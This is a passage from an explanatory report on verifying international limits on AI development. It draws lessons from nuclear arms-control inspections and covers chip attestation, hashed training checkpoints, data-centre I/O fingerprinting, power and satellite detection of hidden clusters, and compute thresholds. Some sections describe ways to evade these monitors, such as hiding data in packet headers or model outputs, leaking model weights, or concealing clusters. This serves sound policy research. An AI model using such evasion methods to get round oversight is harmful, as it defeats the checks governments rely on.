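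Carbon dioxide also causes harm gradually. If a country hid emissions of 100 million tonnes a year for ten years, those emissions would warm the world by roughly 0.0005°C. Other governments would have time to discover the deception and demand larger cuts. They could not fully undo the harm, because much of the carbon dioxide would stay in the air for centuries, and the country might by then have built power stations that it would be reluctant to close. If many countries did the same, the warming would add up.

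A slow and incomplete check can therefore be adequate when each year of cheating adds only a little to a large total and the cheating can still be stopped. But six years would be far too long to wait to find out that a state had prepared a biological attack, or perhaps that it had trained a dangerous AI system.

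## Whether computing can be monitored without exposing secrets

A government would have to monitor a rival's data centres while the computers are running to find out quickly whether the rival is training a dangerous AI system. Those computers may hold a company's most valuable models, and some may do work for armed forces and spy agencies. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem because a close look at a warhead can reveal its design. In the 1980s they solved one version of this problem with a neutron detector.

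### One warhead or three

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. It covered the Soviet SS-20, which carried three warheads, but not the SS-25, which carried one and could fly 10,500 km. The two missiles' first stages looked alike, and the Soviet Union planned to convert some SS-20 bases for the SS-25. Each SS-25 travelled in a sealed canister, so American negotiators worried that a canister might conceal an SS-20.

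A missile with three warheads gives off a different pattern of neutrons from a missile with one. In the summer of 1989, an American team measured one-warhead and three-warhead missiles at two Soviet bases, and the Soviet escorts confirmed the readings on the spot. Later inspectors placed their detector outside a missile's canister and compared the new reading with the earlier ones. According to FAS's *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, an SS-25 passed if the two differed by no more than 50%. Otherwise the host had to open the canister. The inspectors could also choose one canister at random for the host to open, whatever the readings.

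If the warheads gave off neutrons at about the same rate, three would produce a reading about 200% higher than one, so the 50% tolerance left plenty of room for error. The random opening discouraged the host from tampering with the readings. The inspectors learned which missile was in the canister but very little about how its warhead worked. Both sides recorded the data, so neither had to take the other's word for the result.

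This was the treaty's only check on the nuclear parts of the weapons, according to *Radiation detection in treaty verification*. Inspectors later used the same equipment under START and New START to confirm that objects the host had declared non-nuclear were non-nuclear, according to Sandia Lab News. In each case, inspectors could answer a narrow question with a crude measurement.

### Checking a warhead without seeing it

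Inspectors would need a much more revealing measurement to confirm that an object is a real warhead, for example before watching a country dismantle it. Persbo and Bjorningstad think inspectors could often spot a fake, but could not prove their judgement without opening the weapon and learning critical design secrets. They conclude that inspectors must accept some uncertainty.

An *information barrier* can reduce the uncertainty. A sealed instrument takes a detailed measurement but shows only the answer to an agreed question. For example, it might show a green light if a container holds more than a set amount of weapons-grade plutonium and a red light if it doesn't. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such a system from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative, and scientists demonstrated a prototype in 2009.

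Both sides have to trust the sealed instrument. The inspector may suspect that an instrument built by the host has a hidden way to turn on the green light, and the host may suspect that one built by the inspector secretly stores the measurements. Calibration is also difficult, because inspectors may have to use unclassified test material that is quite unlike what the instrument will measure. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) report in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* that the Trilateral Initiative lost political momentum before its members had settled how to authenticate the equipment. Britain, Norway, Sweden and the United States later ran exercises on the same problems.

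In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a check that would never record the secret. They borrowed the *zero-knowledge proof* from cryptography, which lets one party prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The inspector starts with a warhead that is almost certainly real, such as one from a missile chosen at random, and checks whether a second object is identical. A machine fires neutrons through each object at a row of detectors.

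Suppose a real warhead lets 300 neutrons through to one detector and 700 to another. Before the test, the host secretly loads the first detector with a count of 700 and the second with 300. If the object is a real warhead, these two and every other detector in the row finish at about 1,000. The inspector sees only nearly identical numbers, which contain no information about the design.

A dishonest host could load the detectors so that a fake would pass. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which set to use on which object. A host who has prepared one set for the real warhead and one for the fake has a 50% chance of escaping detection in each round. After five rounds, the inspector has about a 97% chance of catching the fake. Experimenters have tried the method on metal cubes, which are much simpler than warheads.

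No arms treaty has used an information barrier or a zero-knowledge check on warheads. Mayhew and colleagues explain that past treaties dealt with warheads only indirectly, through counting rules.

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Zhukov, 2025) proposes applying cryptography to a country's records instead. Each warhead would have a digital "passport" covering its whole life, and the country could prove that its records complied with a treaty without publishing them. This could replace some inspections, but someone would still have to compare records with real warheads occasionally, because a mathematical proof cannot show that they match.

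These methods all involve *demonstrable control* over information, a term from Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021). The host needs to limit what inspectors collect and confirm that they have kept to the limit. A promise not to look gives the host little assurance, because American and Soviet inspection teams routinely did some intelligence work, and both governments quietly accepted it.

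### Four questions and six ways to answer them

Inspectors could check a missile because it gave off something they could measure. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that nobody has a comparable measurement for detecting a harmful AI system before it does harm. That fairly describes the problem of judging safety, but finding out what a computer did is a different task. For that task, AI inspectors have an advantage over nuclear inspectors because they can repeat part of a computation and check whether they get the same result.

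Baker and colleagues consider how to monitor work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. Their four subgoals correspond to the four routes to cheating described earlier.

| What the inspector has to establish | What a violator might do instead |
|---|---|
| Declared work is what the developer says it is | Describe AI training as a weather simulation |
| Declared work follows the rules | Honestly declare forbidden training data and hope nobody notices |
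| Declared computers do no undeclared work | Run a second training job in secret |
| There are no undeclared computers | Hide a data centre |

The paper describes six layers of verification. Any one layer, if complete, could in principle achieve all four subgoals, so the others would serve as backups.

| Layer | How it would work | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of what they have run | Inspectors have to trust the chips and whoever made them |
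| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data that passes between chips | The best versions need redesigned equipment next to the chips |
| Analog sensors | Meters measure power use and similar signals, and trusted computers re-run parts of the declared work | The measurements are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees can report violations in confidence | A violator may tell only a few loyal people |
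| Interviews | Inspectors question employees | Employees may lie well |
| National intelligence | Spy agencies look for violations | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

The chip-based layer could reveal the most about a computation with the least guesswork. It relies on *secure boot*, which allows a chip to start only with approved basic software. That software could make the chip sign a certificate for each job, stating which code and data produced which model. A second feature, *Confidential Computing*, lets two parties run a program they have both approved on their secret data, without either seeing the other's data. Britain's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot safety test with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy tools.

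However, researchers have repeatedly broken the security features of chips from well-known companies, sometimes on small budgets. A government may also suspect that a rival's chip designers have left a backdoor. Manufacturers generally can't repair hardware flaws once a chip is made. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million AI chips, roughly the number Nvidia shipped to data centres in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each.

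Taps and sensors avoid some of these problems because they are separate devices, which engineers can keep simple and both sides can examine. Engineers could also fit them to chips already in use. But they observe a chip only from outside, so the inspector has to infer what the chip was doing.

### One training run, step by step

Suppose a developer declares the training run from the earlier example, in which 16,000 H100 chips train a model with 400 billion parameters for 26 days. If the developer saves a copy of the unfinished model, called a *checkpoint*, every hour, it will have about 630 checkpoints by the end.

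The developer could keep its checkpoints, data and code, and give the inspector a *hash* of each file, which is a short string of characters calculated from the file. Any change to the file produces a different hash, and nobody can practically reconstruct a large file from its hash. The inspector therefore sees none of the contents, but would notice if the developer later swapped in different files.

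Next, the inspector picks 30 of the hourly segments at random to check whether the training happened as described. Trusted computers load the checkpoint from the start of each segment, repeat that hour of training, and compare the result with the next checkpoint. If the developer had falsified 10% of the segments, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If it had falsified only 1%, the chance would be 26%. The repeated work would use about 5% as much computing as the original run.

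A match would be good evidence but not proof. The same calculation can give slightly different results on different machines, so the inspector has to tolerate small discrepancies. Baker and colleagues also list developing better tests for false records among the problems researchers still have to solve.

The trusted computers would be in what Baker and colleagues call a *trusted cluster*. The inspector supplies and secures the machines, while the developer controls the room around them. The developer's guards make sure nobody leaves with a storage device, and metal shielding can block radio signals. Only a short result comes out. The inspector can therefore trust the calculation, and the developer can trust that its model has stayed in the room.

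The inspector uses the same cluster to check whether the run followed the rules. Programs could count the operations, search the training data for forbidden biological sequences, or test the finished model for dangerous abilities. The inspector might receive only "pass" or "fail", and can also keep the test questions secret. How well a pass indicates that a model is safe is a separate problem.

The inspector also needs to know whether the chips did anything else. Over 26 days, 16,000 chips provide about 10 million chip-hours. If the declared training should have taken only 8 million, the inspector would want to know how the other 2 million were used. A secret job might also make the declared one look unusually slow, or make the chips use more power than expected.

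This accounting is too rough to catch small violations. An error of 5% in a run this size could hide 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, more than the 10²⁴ at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training. Baker and colleagues accept that sensors suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing. Fewer agreements will be able to tolerate it as developers learn to do more with less computing.

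To look for undeclared computers, inspectors would track chips from manufacture to destruction, checking random samples in person and perhaps using cameras. The developer would have to reveal how many chips it owns and where they are, and a rival could use that list to choose targets in a war. But Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, despite the same danger.

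Finally, inspectors can talk to employees. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would do so would be 94%. If only 20 trusted people knew, the chance would fall to 18%. Employees could see some of their employer's declarations in confidence. They could also meet inspectors regularly, so that a meeting would not identify anyone as an informer. Baker and colleagues warn that automation may reduce the number of people who know what a laboratory is doing.

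| Check | What the inspector learns | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of files | That the developer has committed to a fixed set of records | The contents of the files |
| Repeating segments | Whether the sampled records are accurate | The model, data and code |
| Testing against the rules | Pass or fail | The model and data |
| Sensors | When the chips were busy and roughly how hard they worked | The details of the calculation |
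| Tracing chips | How many there are, where they are and who owns them | What the chips are computing |
| Interviews and reports from staff | Whether employees reveal a violation | Anything outside the agreed questions, if employees keep to them |

Some data centres could avoid much of this scrutiny by making large training runs impractical. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry answers to users but would be too slow for the groups to train a large model together.

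Training a model across several groups of chips requires far more traffic between groups than running a model does. If each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second and each token takes up about 4 bytes, the group needs to send about 1 megabyte a second. Training a model with 400 billion parameters could mean exchanging 800 gigabytes after each step, which would take about nine days at that speed. Developers can compress this data, so negotiators would have to set the traffic limit with a good margin. Inspectors would need physical access to the equipment but would not have to see any code.

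### A record of everything that goes in and out

The most detailed recent design monitors the boundary of the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that would hash all the data entering or leaving. This would make it much harder for a developer to get the results of secret work out, though it would not directly stop the work itself.

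Data travels in packets, each with a header that works like an address label. A sender can freely choose some of the numbers in the header and could hide a message in them. The device would overwrite those numbers with random ones. It would also release packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing would carry little information. To keep either side from controlling the random numbers, each would commit to a number before seeing the other's, and the device would combine the two.

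The device would then hash the packets' contents and send only the hashes to the inspector. An optical splitter, a simple component that divides a beam of light, would give the developer a copy of everything the inspector received. This is a practical form of demonstrable control. Each side can watch the other's equipment at work, so they don't need a processor they both trust.

Later, the inspector would choose some of the hashes, and the developer would have to send the original data to a secure facility. Computers there would repeat the work and check whether it produced the same hash. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

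Even a hash can leak secrets if it covers too little text. A typical language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 200,000. If the device hashed one token at a time in a predictable format, the inspector could calculate all 200,000 possible hashes in advance and use them to look up each token. Cankaya and colleagues therefore propose hashing longer stretches of output.

They estimate that the equipment would be cheap. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, would send out about 40 gigabytes a second if it packaged each token separately. Storing a year of this traffic would take about 1,260 petabytes of hard drives (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), which would cost €22.5 million. That is less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre, and more efficient storage could reduce it greatly. They expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration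 device in a few months.

Nobody has yet tested the complete design in hardware. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, roughly 8,000 times too slow for the data centre in the example. Cankaya and colleagues say that other engineers have built similar filters that run at 100 gigabits a second, and that stock exchanges already use comparable taps to record trades. So the required speed is probably achievable, but skilled attackers have not tried to defeat the whole system.

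The largest remaining gap is that a dishonest developer could hide information in the model's answers, because the inspector has to tolerate small differences when repeating a computation. In the worst case Cankaya and colleagues consider, a data centre with 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The best remedy is to make the computation exactly repeatable, so the inspector would not have to tolerate any differences. Inspectors would still have to monitor the site, because the device would be useless if the building had any other connection to the outside world.

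### How ready the technology is

Harack and colleagues published their judgement of what states could verify in July 2025.

| Type of agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling resources for a shared project | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies through computing controls | No | Maybe |
| Regulating computation in data centres | No | Yes |
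| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The researchers' conclusion that data centres could be monitored without exposing secrets is more impressive because they chose difficult assumptions. They assumed that developers could train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that better methods would quickly reduce the computing needed, and that armies and spy agencies would use AI for secret work that a treaty might have to cover. Even so, they think states could succeed by installing special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres and building one data centre that both sides had verified.

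This is still a forecast about equipment that nobody had built, and it depends on "serious effort", which is a demanding condition. Baker and colleagues found plausible answers to every technical obstacle they identified, but warn that the chip-based and device-based layers "will likely be circumventable" until research makes substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart concluded that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research before they could be used. These groups largely agree about the current state of the technology, and their optimism depends on research that governments or donors would have to fund.

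Early funding was small. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of monitoring devices, and another $2 million to $10 million expected for related hardware in 2025. The 2024 grants would have bought fewer than 140 H100 chips at $30,000 each.

There has been some progress since. Cankaya and colleagues cite research showing that AI models can give exactly repeatable answers when the hardware, software and grouping of requests stay the same. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released software that does this in a leading model, apparently with little loss of speed. This is the most encouraging development, because repeatable answers would help with re-running work and closing the gap in the boundary device. A project called TamperSec is developing enclosures to protect AI hardware from physical tampering.

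Progress on trustworthy chips has been less encouraging. An Oxford study from April 2026 (Cankaya et al.) reviewed ways to check that a factory had made a chip to the agreed design, and found that no single method gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. The boundary device avoids the need for a mutually trusted chip, but it is still only a design. None of this work has produced a complete system that two rival governments have tested against each other.

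States could start sooner with simpler methods. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, and Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. They argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready, but governments find such access especially hard to accept. The tools that would reveal the least generally need the most work, so an early agreement would require more openness than a later one.

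### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley argues that these problems make one another worse. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors may see. Its rival is then less certain that the government is complying, and the agreement's opponents in the rival country use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks. Stricter checks require more access, which makes the first government more afraid of spying.

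Even if inspectors received only summaries of declared training runs, a long series of them could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Records of chip failures could show how reliable a country's computers are. A rival could combine this information with satellite images, job advertisements and power use, and store it all until better software could extract more. A government therefore has to consider what its rival might infer from this data years later.

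The risk of exposure depends on which secret a government wants to protect. If an inspector received one pass-or-fail answer for every hour of the example run, the answers would contain about 630 bits, while the model, at 16 bits per parameter, would contain 6.4 trillion bits. A strict limit on what leaves a trusted cluster can therefore protect a model very well. But no filter can hide the size and timing of a training run if the developer has to declare them. Vaynman makes the same point about military bases, where the trade-off is "immutable" if the fact that proves compliance is also the fact a rival could exploit.

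Daley's loop is a real but avoidable risk. It begins when a government that fears spying cuts off information that inspectors need. The neutron detector gave American inspectors more certainty while revealing little else, so both sides gained. An AI monitoring device that did the same could slow the loop or prevent it.

Daley calls his first remedy "filterability". An inspection system should be able to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected side should be able to confirm what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Engineers would have to measure how much information leaks when inspectors ask many questions or combine the answers with other data. The splitter in the boundary device illustrates the idea well, but Daley concedes that researchers have measured and reduced leaks in only six limited tasks, none involving a whole system facing a hostile state.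 Filters on official inspections also cannot limit what spy agencies learn by other means.

Daley also wants experts to test claims that a government could evade an agreement. The tests would use assumptions that both sides had accepted in advance, and the experts would disclose who funded the work, have others repeat it, and report how uncertain the results were. A panel with security clearance would handle the most sensitive tests and publish its conclusions without explaining how to cheat. The tests could help negotiators tell which objections are right. But legislators and other governments would have to trust conclusions they could not check, and Daley admits that the panel would be useless if the parties did not trust it.

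The most promising remedy is joint testing before negotiations begin, in short rounds that could start unofficially. Scientists from rival countries could run an agreed workload in a small data centre, try to cheat, and measure both what the monitors missed and what they revealed. Neither government would have to expose its best models. The results would give negotiators evidence they largely lack now about the trade-off between catching cheating and protecting secrets. Rivals would also learn something about evasion, so they would have to agree beforehand on what to share.

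Daley expects these measures to slow the loop but not break it. Inspectors also need to detect a forbidden run early, because discovering it after the developer has finished and copied the model gives them no warning. Daley therefore wants chips to report during training, with a quick procedure for challenging suspicious activity. But continuous reports would also give a rival a more detailed picture of how the laboratory works.

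## Whether a limit on computing power keeps its link to the danger

An inspector can know exactly how much computing power a developer used to train a model and still not know what the model can do. When researchers find better methods, the same amount of computing power produces a more capable model, so a limit that once kept dangerous models out of reach may later allow them. The case for limiting computing power depends on how quickly methods improve and on whether governments can find the smaller groups of chips that would then be enough to train a dangerous model.

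### How fast the requirement is falling

Researchers usually measure progress in algorithms by how much the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that found it falls by a factor of two to six. The report gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI probably trained with less compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 does better on many tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that algorithms improve about threefold a year, based on the falling price of reaching a given test score with openly available models, after adjusting for cheaper hardware.

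Other estimates are much higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an informal review by a research group that tracks AI trends, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty with the 16-chip limit, published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which finds that the compute developers need to match an ability somebody else has already reached may halve every two months.

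The estimates differ so much partly because companies seldom publish how much compute they use and tests go out of date. Developers can also train a new model on an older model's answers. Epoch AI mentions an early case in which the new model kept 97% of the older one's ability with about 3% of the compute. This method helps imitators more than leaders, since somebody has to build the older model first.

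Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips of the H100 class, which together perform 4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a size that the largest runs have probably now passed, would take

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days.

If the compute needed for the same ability falls threefold a year, it will be 27 times smaller after three years. The same chips could then finish in about 11 days, and 1,000 chips could finish in about 107. The result depends heavily on the yearly fall:

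| Yearly fall in compute needed | 10,000 chips, after three years | 1,000 chips | 100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 36 days | 1 year | 10 years |
| Threefold | 11 days | 107 days | 3 years |
| Tenfold | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

The example assumes that the chips work at about 40% of their top speed in a 16-bit number format and do not improve. A lower-precision format would roughly halve all the times. The example also assumes that the fall continues at a steady rate and is the same for small and large runs.

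That last assumption may be wrong. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small language models with and without the main innovations of the period. Even after adding other researchers' estimates for innovations they had not tested, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain.

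Most of the missing gain seems to appear only in large runs. The researchers compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach a modest standard and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to runs of about 10²² FLOP, the trend for notable models in 2023, they estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. Nearly all of it came from switching to transformers and from better balancing a model's size with the amount of text it learns from.

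If this is right, better algorithms help someone with a small hidden cluster much less than they help a leading company, and the columns for 1,000 and 100 chips may be too pessimistic. A compute limit could also slow the discovery of new methods. But Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to runs more than ten thousand times larger than their experiments and did not test improvements in training data, which Epoch AI considers a major cause of recent progress. Researchers under a treaty might also look for different methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that a lasting shortage of compute could lead them to develop methods that suit small runs.

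### What a limit on training leaves out

A limit on training compute does not count the computing a model uses when it answers a question. Reasoning models give better answers by working through a problem at length first. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to reasoning models improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would, although these models cost much more to run. A developer could therefore stay under a training limit and recover some of the lost ability by letting the model work for longer.

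*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) suggests that governments might then have to monitor how people use models as well as how developers train them. But if producing dangerous results took a great deal of computing, only large clusters could do it, and inspectors would already be monitoring those.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, calculates that developers could exceed proposed thresholds by spreading a training run over many small sites, though costs would rise and efficiency would fall. Rahman recommends memory limits for unregistered clusters, chip tracking, whistleblower programmes and inspections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training keeps improving, governments could within a decade lose the ability to detect large runs by physical means.

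A training limit cannot control copies of a model that already exists. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it. The best openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett calls verified deletion an unsolved problem. Training itself puts copies on many chips and produces a series of saved checkpoints, so a developer who destroyed them all could not prove it to a rival. Inspectors would then have to monitor every cluster that could run the model. The difficulty of controlling copies is the strongest reason for trying to stop a dangerous model before anyone trains it.

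### Finding chips that nobody has declared

The checks on declared data centres do not help if the training happens somewhere else. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide enforcement into three sub-problems and ask how each changes as a violation requires fewer chips.

| Sub-problem | What governments have to do | As fewer chips become enough |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing escape from the control regime | Stop monitored facilities from breaking the rules | Costs rise, but inspectors can still have a facility shut down |
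| Preventing uncontrolled resource acquisition | Make sure new chips go to monitored facilities | Tracking still works while only a few companies can make the chips |
| Detecting hidden capacity | Find existing chips outside the system | This fails first |

There are about 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, and Epoch AI has identified the facilities that hold 15% of them. It looked only for large sites, so a full search would find more. Epoch AI could also link 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, though knowing the owner does not always reveal where a chip is. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That would be enough for 100 clusters like the one in the example.

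Satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. In one test, software searching satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Smaller sites are harder to identify because they use the same kinds of cooling equipment as hospitals and hotels. In the worked example, a government would have a good chance of seeing the original cluster, which has 10,000 chips and runs for most of a year. Three years later, it might not notice the 1,000 chips that could do the same work in 107 days.

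Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10-megawatt figure rests on a single analysis of public data, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They also say that deliberate concealment needs more study, and that governments cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They do not examine legal or commercial obstacles, how rivals would check each other's domestic enforcement, or what should happen after a violation is discovered.

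Hiding a site that large would still be difficult. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers a seabed data center with the computing power of 100,000 H100s. It concludes that such a site could be hidden in principle, but that satellites watching shipyards and cable-laying vessels would be much more likely to reveal the project during construction.

Electricity records could expose much smaller sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 American homes. A cluster with its own meter would stand out, but inspectors would have to visit to find one that shared a meter with a larger business. Parshall estimates that fewer than 3,000 random visits a year would give a 95% chance of finding, within two years, at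 least one site of a distributed 10²⁶ FLOP run. For comparison, American workplace safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year.

This method also becomes weaker as algorithms improve, because smaller runs need fewer sites, which leaves fewer for inspectors to find. Parshall's estimate rises to about 24,000 visits a year for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose the compute needed fell 27-fold, as in the worked example, and the number of sites shrank in proportion. An inspection programme with a 95% chance of catching the original run would then have only about a 10% chance of catching the new one.

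The estimates also assume that inspectors can trust the meters and recognise every hidden cluster they visit. A government could reasonably rely on these assumptions at home, but to check a rival it would need honest records from the rival's whole electricity grid. Parshall sets privacy aside, though it is an obstacle. Sacramento's electricity utility gave police lists of customers with loads above 3.8 kilowatts, and a digital rights group sued.

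### Restricting research

The draft treaty would also restrict research into better methods, to slow the fall in the compute requirement. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more than eight H100s. Nine of the 36 took almost no computing to test, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

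That is consistent with the finding that the biggest gains appear only in large runs, because a researcher can invent a method on a few chips and still need many more to learn whether it works at scale. The computing behind published innovations was growing about 2.5-fold a year, so a cap might slow future research more than it would have slowed past research. Barnett counted only published successes, which leaves out failed experiments and companies' secret work.

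*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) starts from the same result. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s, so inspectors would have to monitor people and organisations too. The paper lists 28 candidate mechanisms, although Scher says some are not ready to use and others may prove undesirable.

| Target | Examples |
|---|---|
| Secret projects | Rewards for whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, international search warrants |
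| Declared AI organisations | Resident auditors, AI review of computer code, monitoring software on employees' devices |
| Declared chips | Checking training runs for new methods, scanning what users ask models to do |
| The spread of dangerous tools | Keeping AI systems that can do AI research from being built or copied |

One of the more promising ideas is to check training runs in monitored data centres for unfamiliar methods. A secret team might invent one on a few hidden chips, but it could not use that method in a large monitored data centre without exposing itself.

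Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so inspectors could focus on a fairly small group. A criminal ban might also reduce work on frontier AI to 1–10% of its earlier level, though Scher calls this figure speculative. Even at 10%, if progress slowed in proportion, the compute requirement would fall by about 10% a year instead of threefold. But AI systems are taking over more of the research. If they can do most of it, a secret project will need chips and a capable model but few human experts. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

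The measures vary widely in how much they would intrude on privacy and restrict open science. A whistleblower programme requires no new surveillance. Other measures would require researchers to register their plans and submit papers for approval before publication, or to work in secure rooms without their phones. Software might also read what the public types into AI systems. Scher warns that governments could misuse these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

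Scher does not say which research states should ban, so nobody can yet add up these drawbacks. Choosing would be hard, because a cheaper training method could help a hospital build a diagnostic tool or a company build a dangerous model, and outside scientists rely on published methods to find mistakes in companies' safety claims. Placing auditors inside a few leading laboratories seems justified if the danger is as serious as supporters of a ban believe. Reading everyone's conversations with AI systems would be much harder to justify, especially since it would not reveal a secret project that used its own chips.

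### Discovering a breach in time

In the first year of the worked example, inspectors who visited every three months would have several chances to interrupt the 290-day run. Three years later, the same cluster could start and finish an 11-day run between two visits. Once the run ended, copying a one-terabyte model over a connection of one gigabit a second would take a little over two hours. Monitors would therefore have to notice the breach during the run, and someone would need the authority to stop the chips within days.

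*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop improving their models but keep adding chips, so a secret programme could advance faster the later it began. If the follower started one at the beginning of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. If it started after a year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, although the visible gap between the countries would be the same.

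In this model, the leader responds to cheating by restarting its own programme before the follower catches up. At the start of the pause, a 32% chance of detecting cheating in time would be enough to deter the follower. If the follower cheated anyway, it would succeed 68% of the time. As the catch-up time gets shorter, the countries must spend more on monitoring to maintain the same deterrent. In Gan's main example, the necessary monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to them after about 19 months. If the leader needed two months to restart, that point would come after about 11 months.

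Gan chose the costs and benefits for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. The model also assumes the leader suffers a serious strategic loss as soon as the follower overtakes it. With Gan's numbers, the leader would still reach the most advanced stage first, so a government that cared only about finishing first would have less to fear.

Restarting might protect the leader's position, but it would resume the race that the pause was meant to stop. A government worried mainly about losing control of AI would do better to shut down the violator's chips before the run ended. If the violation were discovered after the run, Barnett suggests monitoring the developer's use of the model and watching for attempts to move it. If only a few people had copies, authorities might still stop the model from spreading. Limits on large clusters could prevent a violator from running huge numbers of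 copies, but this would help little if a few copies could do serious harm.

### What defenders of compute limits can reply

Governments could keep the threshold tied to the same danger by lowering it as training methods improve. If the computing power needed to train a given model fell threefold a year, a ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would have to drop to about 10²² FLOP after a little over four years to keep out the same models. The draft treaty lets developers carry out runs of that size without approval. A ban at 10²² FLOP would affect many universities and small companies, and inspectors would have to find clusters far too small for satellites to pick out. Lowering the threshold would therefore work only for as long as governments could find the chips.

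Controls on chip production should last longer. Koopmanschap and Barten expect them to keep working as the threshold falls, because so few companies can make advanced chips or the machines that produce them. In the worst case, states could halt production. If every new chip went to a monitored site, governments would need to search for hidden chips only at the start of the agreement. Baker and colleagues add that suppliers' records could help find them, since data centres need many specialised components besides chips. In Gan's model, faster growth in computing shortens the time available to respond, so a cap on new chips should lengthen it.

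These controls would work better if governments introduced them soon. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the total computing power of untracked chips will grow at about the same rate until tracking begins. Barnett recommends that states begin tracking chips before they decide whether to restrain AI, because nobody knows when restraint would become impossible. Tracking would impose some burden even if governments never used it to enforce a limit, but much less than a ban on training would.

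Compute rules could also aim to give warning instead of preventing every dangerous model. This would work if new abilities usually appeared first in large data centres. They probably still do, since the training compute of frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. However, GPT-5 shows that the best model is not always the one that took the most compute. Suppose smaller groups could reproduce an ability once it took a hundredth of the original compute. Governments would have a little over four years to prepare if the requirement fell threefold a year, two years if it fell tenfold, and just over one year at MIRI's sixtyfold rate. They could use that time to strengthen defences against misuse, but the warning would not protect them from whoever trained the first model.

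## Whether anyone can verify that an AI system is safe

Limiting computing power is an indirect way to prevent dangerous models. Governments could instead regulate safety directly. A company could comply with some safety rules by submitting a form, but nobody knows how to verify compliance with others. The table lists six possible rules, from easiest to hardest to check.

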